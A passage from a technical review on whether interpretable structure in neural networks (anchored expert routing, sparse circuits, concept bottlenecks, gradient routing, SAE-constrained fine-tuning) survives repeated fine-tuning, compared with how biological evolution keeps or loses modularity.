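| Plain | 0.575 | 46.9% | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Load balancing | 0.554 | 42.0% | 31.9 | 15.0 |
| Router Prior Bias | 0.631 | 48.5% | 45.8 | 19.5 |
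| Anchored router weights | 0.628 | 48.0% | 44.4 | 19.3 |

The gain in accuracy is large, but the differences in structure are small. Even with soft anchoring, more than half of the expert choices changed in a single round of fine-tuning. The NMI figures also overstate how much structure survived. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's graph with random graphs that kept only each expert's popularity, NMI fell by just 0.05 for Router Prior Bias. Most of the 0.63 therefore seems to come from popular experts staying popular.

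The accuracy gain doesn't carry over to every model either. Plain fine-tuning on maths lowered Moonlight's average over twelve benchmarks from 19.4 to 18.5, which left a lot of room for improvement. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, anchoring and plain fine-tuning were indistinguishable after maths training, at 57.6 and 57.0 overall, and plain fine-tuning was slightly ahead after code training, at 64.1 against 63.1. With a different set of maths data, anchoring's advantage on Moonlight shrank from eight points to one. Load balancing came last in all three of these comparisons, though its deficit on Qwen's coding data was within the noise.

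### Soft and hard constraints on routing

If keeping the old groups caused the higher accuracy, forcing the model to keep them should work at least as well. Lee and colleagues tested this with a hard version of their method. During training, this version ignored the router's scores when choosing experts and sent every token in a question to the six experts the old router had used most for that question. It chose experts for the answer in the same way. Other versions first shuffled the experts' identities, either within groups or across them.

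| Constraint during maths training | Grouping kept | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 20.3 |
| Soft, original pattern | 0.631 | 28.3 |
| Soft, shuffled within groups | 0.632 | 27.2 |
| Hard, original pattern (one run) | 0.634 | 24.1 |
| Hard, shuffled within groups | 0.634 | 18.8 |
| Hard, shuffled across groups | 0.642 | 3.6 |

The fairest way to test the effect of hardness is to compare the hard and soft constraints on the original pattern. In matched single runs, the hard version scored 24.1 and the soft one 28.4. After training on code, the gap was wider, at 31.5 against 39.7, and the hard version did slightly worse than no constraint.

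The fall to 3.6 is larger but is weaker evidence about the effect of a hard constraint, because that version also sent tokens to experts from the wrong groups. It still has the highest NMI in the table, so we can learn little from NMI here. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the measure's poor resolution when graphs are weakly grouped. The hard constraint may also have left the router mostly unchanged, since the router no longer chose the experts during training. In that case, the old routing would have survived, but the experts it selects would have learned the wrong tasks.

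The hard constraint also does more than preserve the old routing, because it gives every token in a passage the same six experts, whereas the original router chose experts for each token. The results therefore don't show that freezing the router would fail. The study didn't test simply freezing it, which the fine-tuning library Unsloth does by default.

### Stable routing can lead to changed experts

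Anchoring can also start in pretraining. In *AME-TS*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model to forecast time series such as daily shop sales. They assigned experts in advance to four properties of a series: how predictable, seasonal, trending or sparse it is. A penalty during pretraining encouraged but did not force the router to follow these assignments.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 20,000 steps on sales data from Walmart and tracked how often each token still went to the same top expert as at the start. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, agreement fell from about 73% early in fine-tuning to about 40%. In the anchored model, it fell only from about 90% to 84%, even when they removed the penalty during fine-tuning. So routing learned under a soft constraint can outlast the constraint, at least through one round of fine-tuning on one dataset.

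Even if a router keeps sending the same inputs to the same experts, the experts may process them differently. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguished changes in routing from changes in the experts. They added LoRA experts and a router to a frozen model that reads images and text, trained these additions on eight tasks in sequence, and saved a copy after each task. When they gave the later copies test questions from the first task, the router's choices drifted further and further from the original ones.

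Next they froze the experts from each copy and retrained only the router on the first task. If the experts had kept the skill, this should have restored the original accuracy. Instead, accuracy on the first task stayed below its original level and tended to fall along the chain, with sharp drops after the second and fifth tasks, so the experts themselves had lost part of the skill. An auditor who checks only the routing of a copy late in the chain would miss this loss.

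Xie and colleagues' remedy constrains both parts. For the router, they keep a running summary of which directions in the activations past inputs have used. Let *P* be the projection onto the directions that past inputs barely use. The part of an update Δ*W* that lies along those directions then has almost no effect on an old input *x*:

Δ*W P x* ≈ 0

This protects old routing without storing old data. But the old routing can still change, because the method rescales the part of the update along heavily used directions instead of removing it. For the experts, the method estimates how much an update would change the outputs on past inputs and penalises only the amount above a set budget, which is a compromise between soft and hard constraints.

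### Experts trained apart

Another way to protect an expert is to keep training on other tasks from changing its weights. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model and trained separate experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. Each expert trained beside a frozen copy of the chat model's feed-forward layers, called the anchor. The researchers then combined the four experts and the anchor into one model, averaged the layers the experts share, and trained a new router on a small sample of data.

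By design, training the code expert can't change the maths expert's weights, which made the combined model easy to upgrade. Replacing an old code expert with a better one raised the model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and moved its maths, tool-use and safety scores by less than half a point.

However, the experts learned little or nothing when the researchers froze all the shared layers, as earlier work had done in pretraining. Reinforcement learning on maths made no progress. The tool-use expert, which has to learn new special tokens, scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no tool training. Unfreezing the layers that read and write tokens raised its score to 46.4. The final recipe therefore unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage, and all of them for reinforcement learning. A developer who follows this recipe gives up the guarantee for the attention layers, where much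 of a language model's computation takes place.

Freezing a module's weights does not guarantee that its performance will be preserved. The frozen anchor has the same feed-forward weights as the original chat model, but the chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7 in the combined model. The anchor now receives different activations from the shared layers, and its output is mixed with that of four other experts.

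The experts also do not behave like four independent specialists. Before the merger, the maths expert and the anchor together scored 55.8 on maths. The table shows the results of limiting how many experts the combined model could use for each token.

| Experts used per token | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 91.9 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 94.5 |
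| 5 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |

The combined model lost more than half of its maths ability when it used only two experts per token, although two had been enough before. The router may be bad at picking the right two, since its training didn't require it to choose so few. Either way, building a model with separate weights doesn't ensure that its functions will be separate.

Two further drawbacks are that the model grows with every new expert and that replacing the anchor means retraining all the others. Adding capabilities one by one worked well over four steps, with maths scores staying between 56 and 59, but the experiment did not test repeated rounds of training on the same expert.

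### Networks with very few connections

Expert modules divide a model into large blocks, and each block can be as hard to interpret as any other network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, work at the level of single connections. They trained small models on Python code and forced most weights to be exactly zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

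After each ordinary training step, the method keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with all weights in use and gradually lowers the number kept. The pattern of kept connections, or mask, can change during training because the optimiser still computes updates for the zero weights. A removed connection returns if its weight grows larger than one of those kept.

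To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could do it while every other unit stayed fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. Deleting only a task's circuit badly hurt the model's performance on that task.

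The circuit for closing strings has only 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes double from single. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This correct prediction of a new failure is much better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible description of it would be.

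Sparsity makes a weight many times more likely to have a simple description, but most non-zero weights in sparse models still lack one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted single weights, noted where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its rule held up reliably on new text. In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the non-zero weights passed, and in another sparse model 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

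There seems to be no published test of what happens when someone fine-tunes a weight-sparse model, so its persistence can only be inferred from how training works. The developer would have three options:

- Ordinary fine-tuning would destroy exact sparsity almost at once, because the first step gives a small value to nearly every zero weight that receives a gradient. After gentle training, one could probably remove most of these small weights again with little damage.
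- A fixed mask would guarantee that no new connections appear, but it might prevent the model from learning a task that needs one.
- Choosing the survivors afresh after each step would allow new connections. But each matrix has a fixed number of places, so every connection that enters pushes another out. A circuit for something rare, such as an unusual dangerous request, could lose a connection without much effect on the average loss.

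A fixed mask preserves which connections are allowed, but not what each neuron computes. Suppose a neuron adds a signal for double quotes to a signal for single quotes. With weights of 1 and 1, it detects any quotation mark, while with weights of 1 and −1, it distinguishes double from single. The string-closing circuit uses both functions, and changing the sign of one weight turns the detector into the distinguisher without changing the mask. Gentle fine-tuning is unlikely to reverse a large weight in one round, but the mask does not prevent a reversal over many rounds.

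The other obstacle is computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and they doubt that such models will ever reach the frontier. Barez and colleagues confirm that, as of November 2026, researchers still struggle to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

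Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the dense model's answer changed too. Such a sparse copy would describe the dense model as it was at the time, so someone would have to check the maps again after an update to the dense model, as with any other frozen tool.

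### Named concepts and what leaks past them

A concept bottleneck model is readable because it bases its predictions on scores for named concepts. For example, one network scores a picture of a bird on concepts such as "black wings" and "medium-sized", and a second network predicts the species from those scores alone. If the first network wrongly gives "black wings" a low score, a person can correct the score and get a new prediction.

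The architecture guarantees that information passes through the list of scores, but not that each score contains only its named concept. Suppose the model gives crows a score of 0.9 for black wings and ravens 0.8. Both scores mean "yes", so a test of concept accuracy would find no error, but the second network can use the difference to tell crows from ravens. The true concept couldn't separate them, because both birds have black wings. Researchers call this leakage. Formally, a concept leaks when its score shares more information with the final answer, or with another concept, than the true concept does.

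Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, argue that leakage creates an illusion of interpretability. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatments from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on information that none of these concepts covers, and training may hide that information in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly alter the model's information about the spread. Parisini and colleagues consider a bottleneck interpretable only if people can trace each answer to the named concepts.

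*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The main experiment used a bird dataset with only 22 concepts. A strict model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model that also had 500 unnamed activations identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well (AUC 0.937 against 0.939).

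The leaky model also used the concepts in a similar way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models' final layers, and on average 4.3 of the five matched. Between two strict models trained from different random starts, 4.5 matched. Correcting the leaky model's concepts also improved its answers.

This good behaviour depended on an extra loss term, which trains the model to answer correctly when someone sets all its concepts to their true values. Without it, some leaky models almost stopped responding to corrections, and the overlap in the largest weights fell from 4.3 to 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls leakage benign only when the unnamed information stays separate from the part a correction changes.

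The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what a reader needs. Leakage can be harmless if the aim is to correct a model and see it respond sensibly, but not if someone has to explain an answer in full. The weight comparison doesn't settle the matter for that person, because the leaky model's extra 26 points of accuracy must come largely from the unnamed activations, even if the five largest weights belong to named concepts. An auditor would want to know what those activations contain, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

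Neither paper appears to test whether a bottleneck survives repeated fine-tuning, but the training objective suggests what to expect. Joint training minimises

loss = *λ* · (error on concepts) + (error on answers)

Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when *λ* was small. A developer who later trains the model on new pictures with species labels but no concept labels is in effect training with *λ* = 0, so nothing rewards the model for keeping its "black wings" concept tied to black wings in the pictures.

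A stricter design trains the two networks separately and rounds every score to yes or no. It doesn't leak as long as the developer keeps training it that way. If a later developer found a way to train the whole model on the final answers, rounding alone wouldn't prevent leakage, because 22 yes-or-no values can form more than four million combinations. The model could use these combinations to encode species while still displaying the old concept names. Preventing this requires fresh concept labels in every round of training and often reduces accuracy.

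### Choosing where a skill goes

Gradient routing, a technique from 2024, lets developers choose where in a network a skill develops. They label the training data by type and use a different mask for each type. The update for an example is

Δ*θ* = −*η* · *m* · (gradient of the loss)

where *η* is the learning rate and *m* is 1 for weights that the example may change and 0 for the others. If only one block may learn from texts about virology, for instance, the developer can later delete the block and hope that the skill goes with it.

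Suppose a skill requires two parts, *a* and *b*, to add up to 4, and both start at zero. Ordinary training pushes both equally, so each ends at 2, and deleting either leaves half the skill. If gradient routing restricts updates to *a*, then *a* reaches 4, *b* stays at 0, and deleting *a* removes the whole skill.

If a later developer keeps training on the same skill without the masks, nothing changes at first, because *a* already gives the right answer and there is no error to correct. If new data then requires a total of 6, the error changes both parts equally. The old learning stays in *a*, but the new learning is split between the two, so *a* rises to 5 and *b* to 1. Deleting *a* now leaves a sixth of the skill.

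Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can also undo the placement. It takes more from the larger part, and training then makes up the loss in both parts equally, so the gap between *a* and *b* slowly closes. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, the peak values that Lee and colleagues used for Moonlight, the gap would take about 700,000 steps to halve, and their runs lasted only 782 steps. So in typical fine-tuning, new learning is a greater threat to the placement than weight decay.

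While the masks are in use, training on labelled data can change only the parts of the model they allow. Parts outside the chosen one can still learn the skill from unlabelled examples or related topics. The skill will stay in the chosen part only if every later developer labels the data and applies the same masks.

In most tests of gradient routing, researchers have deleted the part of the network chosen to hold a skill and then tried to train the skill back. These tests show how hard the deletion is to undo, which matters for safety. There seems to be no direct test of whether a skill stays only in its chosen part when that part is left intact and the network goes through ordinary fine-tuning, let alone a chain of updates.

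### Keeping a model's vocabulary of features

The methods so far build structure into a model before it is finished. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) instead try to protect features that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, has already learned. They trained an SAE on CLIP's picture representations, froze the SAE, and used it while fine-tuning CLIP to sort pictures into the categories of the ImageNet dataset.

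The SAE-FT method adds two penalties to the usual loss. One penalizes changes to the representation that the SAE's features can't express. The other applies when a picture activates a feature that it didn't activate in the original model, but not when a feature that was already active becomes stronger or weaker. For example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. After fine-tuning, the features for schooners and pirate ships were both still active, but the pirate ship feature had become the stronger of the two.

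The researchers compared this with three alternatives. Plain fine-tuning adds no penalty, weight averaging blends the fine-tuned weights with the originals, and a distance penalty applies to any change in the representation. "New conditions" is average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet, such as one made of sketches.

| Method | Features kept | Variance the old SAE leaves unexplained | ImageNet | New conditions |
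|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 0.22 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 19% | 1.28 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Weight averaging | 43% | 0.65 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Distance penalty | 67% | 0.23 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 78% | 0.25 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Plain fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet made the old dictionary useless, with an unexplained variance well above 1. Language models usually change far less after instruction tuning, and the parent and successor share most of their features. The difference may arise because ImageNet training narrows CLIP's task from matching any picture with any caption to choosing among fixed categories.

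Most of the benefit comes from limiting change of any kind. The simple distance penalty kept 67% of the features and almost all of the accuracy, and the SAE-FT paper describes its method's advantage over that penalty as marginal. SAE-FT's clearest gain was on photographs from wildlife cameras, a task the original CLIP does badly. On photographs from new locations, it scored 38.1, against 34.7 for the distance penalty. A model that needs to change a lot seems to benefit from reweighting its old features.

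The 78% figure also warrants some caution, because the SAE used to measure the overlap is the one whose features the training protected. A model could learn to score well on this SAE while changing in ways the SAE doesn't capture. A second SAE, not used in the training, would give a fairer test, and a partly random SAE would again provide a useful baseline.

Both penalties are soft, so neither guarantees the property it encourages. Accuracy didn't suffer, and the extra work is mainly in training. The developer has to train an SAE, compare every picture's representation with the original model's, and search for good penalty strengths. The finished model runs without the SAE, so it needs no extra compute.

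### What to anchor to in a long chain

Soft anchoring looks like the most practical of these methods, because it lets a model learn and sometimes improves accuracy. But the experiments with Moonlight and CLIP each covered a single round, in which the parent was also the first model. In a longer chain, a developer would have to choose whether to anchor to the latest parent or to the first model.

Suppose the anchor pulls a model back toward a reference model in proportion to the distance between them, and each task is strong enough to hold the model 0.1 away. If each successor is anchored to its parent, these steps can still add up over the chain, as ordinary updates do. Anchoring every successor to the first model instead keeps them all within 0.1 of it, however long the chain becomes.

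The same arithmetic applies to features. If each round kept a random 78% of its parent's features, only 29% of the originals would remain after five rounds. Using the first model's SAE and activations as the reference in every round would pull each successor back towards the first model's features.

Anchoring to the first model also works against what the model has learned since, because it pulls the model back toward its starting point. Once training on the second task begins, nothing preserves the changes made for the first task, and the model gradually loses them. A developer could counter this by mixing examples of earlier tasks into every round, but that would require keeping the old data, and the tasks would still have to share the limited amount of change the anchor allows.

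## When does evolution keep modular structure, and when does it lose it?

Anchors, masks and penalties protect a model's structure only while a developer keeps applying them. Evolution has copied and altered genes for billions of years without a developer, yet many organisms are still modular, with organs and groups of genes that do largely separate jobs. Biologists disagree about why, but each of their explanations depends on a condition under which modules appear or last, and we can ask whether AI training meets that condition.

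### Changing goals with shared parts

Evolution is usually too slow for anyone to watch modules appear, so researchers simulate it. A program keeps a population of small networks, scores each one on a task, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. If the goal never changes, the networks usually don't become modular, even when the task splits neatly into parts.

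In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved modular networks by repeatedly changing the goal. In one task, circuits of simple logic gates received four inputs, *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*, each 0 or 1. The first goal was to detect when *x* differs from *y* and *z* differs from *w*. The second goal replaced "and" with "or", so both goals needed the same two comparisons. Kashtan and Alon switched between the goals every 20 generations, a setup they called modularly varying goals, and the circuits developed a separate module for each comparison. After a switch, adapting to the new goal mainly required rewiring the connections between modules.

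In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson tried varying goals on a pattern-recognition task that Kashtan and Alon had also used. When the goals switched at the most effective rate, the networks became about as modular as those from Clune and colleagues' own method, which had a median *Q* of 0.42. Networks with one fixed goal and no other pressure reached only 0.18. Slow switching had a weaker effect.

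The modules don't last once the goal stops changing. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, a 2007 paper by Parter, Kashtan and Alon, even a network that starts out modular quickly evolves connections that improve its score but make it less modular. A connection between two modules can help with the current goal, and its drawback appears only when the goal changes.

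A small example shows why switching helps. Let a network's output be *ax* + *by*, where *a* and *b* are its weights. Goal 1 is to output 1 for the input (1, 1), so any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 are perfect, including the mixed pair (0.5, 0.5). Goal 2 is to output 1 for the input (1, −1), so *a* − *b* must equal 1. Only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 satisfy both goals, and a network with those weights ignores *y*. If goal 1 then stays in force permanently, (1, 0) loses its advantage, and mutations can move the weights anywhere along the line *a* + *b* = 1 without affecting the score. In the circuits, no single network can satisfy both goals, so the network has to change at every switch, and modules keep that change small. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) analyses a simple model of this process mathematically and suggests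 why changing goals can speed evolution up.

Alternating the target does not always increase modularity. A team that rebuilt the neural-network version of the experiment in 2022 tentatively concluded that the result did not replicate, though the original's outdated conventions made it hard to copy. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, a 2015 simulation of hosts and parasites, the target alternated but modularity did not increase under any settings, even when only half of the trait took part in the contest between host and parasite.

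Modules can also appear without changing goals. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* simulated gene networks that had to produce new patterns of gene activity while preserving old ones. Modules helped because they kept the requirements of one pattern from interfering with another.

Evidence from living things is mixed. Parter, Kashtan and Alon compared the chemical networks of many bacteria and found more modularity in species from variable environments. But Kazuhiro Takemoto repeated the analysis with newer data in 2013 and could not confirm the link.

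### A cost for connections

Clune and colleagues proposed that modules are a side effect of natural selection for networks with fewer and shorter connections. Selection should favour such networks because connections use an organism's material, energy and time.

They tested this with an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side count as objects, and the network must detect whether both sides contain one. Each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. In 50 runs, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible images that a network classified correctly. In another 50, selection also favoured networks with a lower sum of squared connection lengths, but this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

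To test adaptation, the researchers took networks that had reached a perfect score and changed the question to whether either side contains an object. They also tried the reverse change.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity *Q* (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
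| Generations to adapt, "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt, "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results. Making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one did not produce modules, so selection against connections seems to have been necessary.

Selecting for performance alone doesn't favour modular networks, because tangled networks can perform perfectly too. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect scorers throughout the range. The perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular, so selection can favour modules when it also counts that cost. Similarly, of all the rotations that leave the earlier two-unit network's outputs unchanged, only quarter turns keep its two paths separate.

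The faster adaptation is harder to interpret because the connection cost stayed in force after the goal changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting with modules. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) better separated connection cost from modularity by selecting for low cost and good performance but against modularity. The resulting networks were no more modular than those selected for performance alone, yet they adapted faster. They were more hierarchical, meaning that they combined solutions to small subproblems into solutions to larger ones. Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity might explain some or all of the benefit, because sparse networks have fewer connections to adjust.

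A high *Q* also doesn't show that a network has split its task into parts. A connection cost raised modularity even on a task that requires information from all eight pixels, though by less than on the retina task. Networks with lower connection costs aren't always more modular, either. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) evolved networks to forecast a chaotic system. The best networks all had modularity within a narrow range, and evolution reduced their connection cost within that range rather than trading it off against modularity.

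Clune and colleagues say that functional modules make evolved networks easier to understand. That is plausible for a retina network with a few dozen connections and a known left-right split, but they did not test whether people find the modular networks easier to understand.

### The same trait from different genes

These simulations select directly for performance on a task, and their networks are tiny. Real organisms provide longer histories, although nobody can rerun them.

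Biologists use the term developmental system drift for changes in the genes behind a trait that stays the same. Brewer's yeast and its distant relative *Candida albicans* provide a well-documented example, which Annie Tsong, Alexander Johnson and colleagues described in 2006. Both species have two mating types, **a** and α, and need a certain set of genes to be on in **a** cells and off in α cells. In *Candida*, **a** cells make a protein that switches these genes on. In brewer's yeast, the genes are on by default, and α cells make a different protein that switches them off.

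The researchers compared related species and inferred that the *Candida* arrangement is older. The ancestors of brewer's yeast probably went through a stage in which both controls worked, so they could lose the original one without losing the trait. A test of only which genes were active in each cell type would have found nothing wrong at any point, even though the mechanism had changed from an on-switch to an off-switch.

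The module survived in the sense that the same genes still switch on and off together, but the control over them changed. This is evidence that a mechanism can drift while the division of labour stays the same. Measuring modularity alone would not reveal that drift.

One case can't show how often this happens. Biologists choose examples partly for how striking they are, and comparing living species doesn't reveal whether each step was neutral or had some advantage at the time. Some of the mechanism also survived, since the protein Mcm1 helps control these genes in both species.

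### Parts that come to need each other

In constructive neutral evolution, a system gains dependencies without working any better. In 2012, Gregory Finnigan, Joseph Thornton and colleagues published a detailed case involving a ring of proteins in a molecular pump that cells use. The ring has two kinds of protein in animals but three in fungi, because one of the genes was accidentally duplicated in an ancestor of the fungi.

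At first, either copy could do the work of both. Then each lost the ability to attach to a particular neighbour in the ring. Because the losses differed, each copy could fill a place the other couldn't, and the pump came to need both. A reconstructed version of the ancestral protein did the job of both descendants in modern yeast. Adding one historical mutation to each of two copies of it was enough to make both necessary.

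Such a dependency is easier to create than to remove, because many different mutations can break an attachment but few can restore it. Until it is restored, losing either copy would disable the pump. The pump now has more parts, but they aren't better separated, since removing any one of them stops it.

The reconstruction shows that the new part needed no new function, but it can't prove that the change was neutral when it happened, because the third protein may once have had a benefit that the experiments didn't measure. Complexity also doesn't always build up this way. Many bacteria lose genes they don't need, especially in populations large enough for selection to remove small disadvantages.

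### Cores that hardly change

Some gene networks have stayed nearly fixed for a very long time. In 2003, Veronica Hinman, Eric Davidson and colleagues compared how sea urchin and starfish embryos begin to form a gut. The two groups' last common ancestor lived about 500 million years ago, yet a small set of genes still regulate one another in almost the same way in both animals. Many of the connections around this core have changed.

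Davidson and Douglas Erwin later called such cores kernels. They argued that the genes in a kernel depend on one another so heavily that changing one usually prevents the body part from forming, so natural selection removes the change. If so, the feedback between the genes preserves the core but also makes the role of any single gene harder to work out.

Biologists identify kernels partly by how little they have changed, so it is partly circular to cite their stability as evidence that important networks in general resist change. The yeast mating genes were important too, and their control changed completely. Comparing a few surviving groups also gives little evidence of how many lineages altered a kernel and died out.

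### How the changes arise

Evolution makes random changes and keeps those that work, whereas training calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error and adjusts many weights together. This difference matters most for the dependencies and the kernels. Evolution has trouble undoing a dependency when doing so takes two rare mutations at once, but one training step can adjust both parts. A computation that seems locked in place by its connections may therefore be easier to change by training than its biological counterpart is by evolution. Still, the gradient points towards a simpler arrangement only if simplicity reduces the loss.

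A gradient also vanishes when there is no error left to correct, whereas mutations continue to occur. In the two-weight example, a trained network at (1, 0) would stay there after goal 1 became permanent, unless noise moved it. Real training is noisy, and this noise seems to have worn away unused representations in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Noise is the part of training most similar to evolutionary drift.

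Modularity can also depend on how mutations change the strength of connections. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that multiply a connection's strength by a random number with mutations that add a random number to it. When the goals were modular, only multiplication produced modules. Changing a connection of strength 0.01 by 10% leaves it between 0.009 and 0.011, while adding 0.1 makes it 0.11. Multiplication therefore keeps weak connections near zero. The paper describes it as a better model of biological mutation. Optimisers used in training add a step to each weight, so the usual fine-tuning of a model doesn't keep weak connections near zero in this way.

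### What counts as a connection cost in training

Weight decay, which developers commonly use, resembles a connection cost but often doesn't work as one. The original and rotated forms of the two-unit network show the difference between weight decay and a connection cost.

| | Separate paths | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 7 | 9.8 |
| Sum of squared weights (L2) | 15 | 15 |

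A penalty on the number of connections or on the L1 sum favours separate paths. Weight decay penalises the L2 sum, which is the same whether or not the paths are separate, so it does not favour either arrangement.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute four independent functions of four inputs. Ordinary training still mixed the inputs together. Adding noise of a fixed size, which they show has the same effect as an L2 penalty, did not help. Noise that grew with a neuron's activity did produce four modules, because mixing signals then added more noise. But the training data needed grew exponentially with the number of functions.

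Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks on five arithmetic tasks with different L1 and L2 penalties. They scored each weight by how much its importance was concentrated on particular tasks. In the deepest layer, the median score rose from 0.28 without a penalty to 0.88 with a fairly strong L1 penalty. An L2 penalty gave less specialised layers and larger, less effective task circuits. The first layer remained largely shared between tasks in every case, so the penalty did not divide the whole network into separate modules.

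The cost has to be at the right level. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied one to small networks trained by reinforcement learning to navigate. Raising the cost first separated horizontal from vertical navigation. Past a certain point, the networks kept only information about the goal, and then performance collapsed.

Large language models, however, develop specialised parts without any explicit penalty on connections. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, while two from different domains shared 3.0%. Disrupting one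 task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

So a connection cost isn't necessary for functional modularity. Han and colleagues suggest that using separate neurons for different kinds of computation prevents interference between them, both in the computation itself and in learning. This is close to the specialisation theory in biology. But they did not measure the models' structural modularity, and the two kinds of modularity do not always occur together, as Béna and Goodman found in their networks.

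All six models had also gone through instruction tuning, so the specialisation existed after at least one update. Without the same measurements on the base models, we can't tell how much of it was inherited from them.

### Do successive tasks share subproblems?

Varying goals produced modules because the same goals kept recurring. The goal switched every 20 generations, or 1,250 times in a run of 25,000. The chain of seven related word-inflection tasks had only six switches, and the model never returned to an earlier task.

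Developers usually train a model on each task for long enough that it does well, which is more like a long period with a fixed goal than rapid switching between goals. In the 2015 simulation, alternating targets produced no modules, which is another reason not to expect modules from a sequence of updates alone.

Training on a mixture of tasks is different because the tasks share skills and recur throughout the run. One batch may require a model to write code, the next to explain code, and a third to solve a maths problem in words. Training has to find weights that work for all of these tasks together, so the better comparison is again with the specialisation theory, in which one gene network has to produce several patterns.

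### Populations and single lineages

The simulations select among hundreds or thousands of competing networks. Fine-tuning usually updates a single model, and its gradient depends on the loss, not on whether another version would adapt faster to a future task. Modules could therefore help the next developer without that benefit affecting whether they survive the current round of fine-tuning.

Selection does happen on a larger scale, when companies choose between checkpoints and users choose which open models to download and modify. But they mostly compare price and performance, and tangled models can score as well as modular ones. If developers began choosing models that were easy to update, or that old monitors still worked on, they would create a selection pressure that hardly exists today.

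Evolution can also combine parts from different individuals. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* simulated populations in places with different goals built from the same subgoals. When populations sometimes died out and neighbours moved in, modular networks evolved, largely because newcomers could combine useful modules from several places. Without extinctions, most networks became non-modular and specialised in their local goal. Combining separately trained experts, as Morrison and colleagues did, resembles this process more closely than repeatedly fine-tuning one model does. Distillation into a student with random starting weights has no good equivalent in genetic evolution, and iterated learning is a better comparison.

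### How many steps are comparable?

A generation in Clune and colleagues' simulations differs from both a training step and a new model version. A typical mutation changed only a few connections, whereas a single training step can change billions of weights slightly. A fine-tuning run may contain thousands of such steps. A chain of twenty models may therefore involve far more weight changes than the whole retina simulation, but only twenty points at which someone might test and reject a model.

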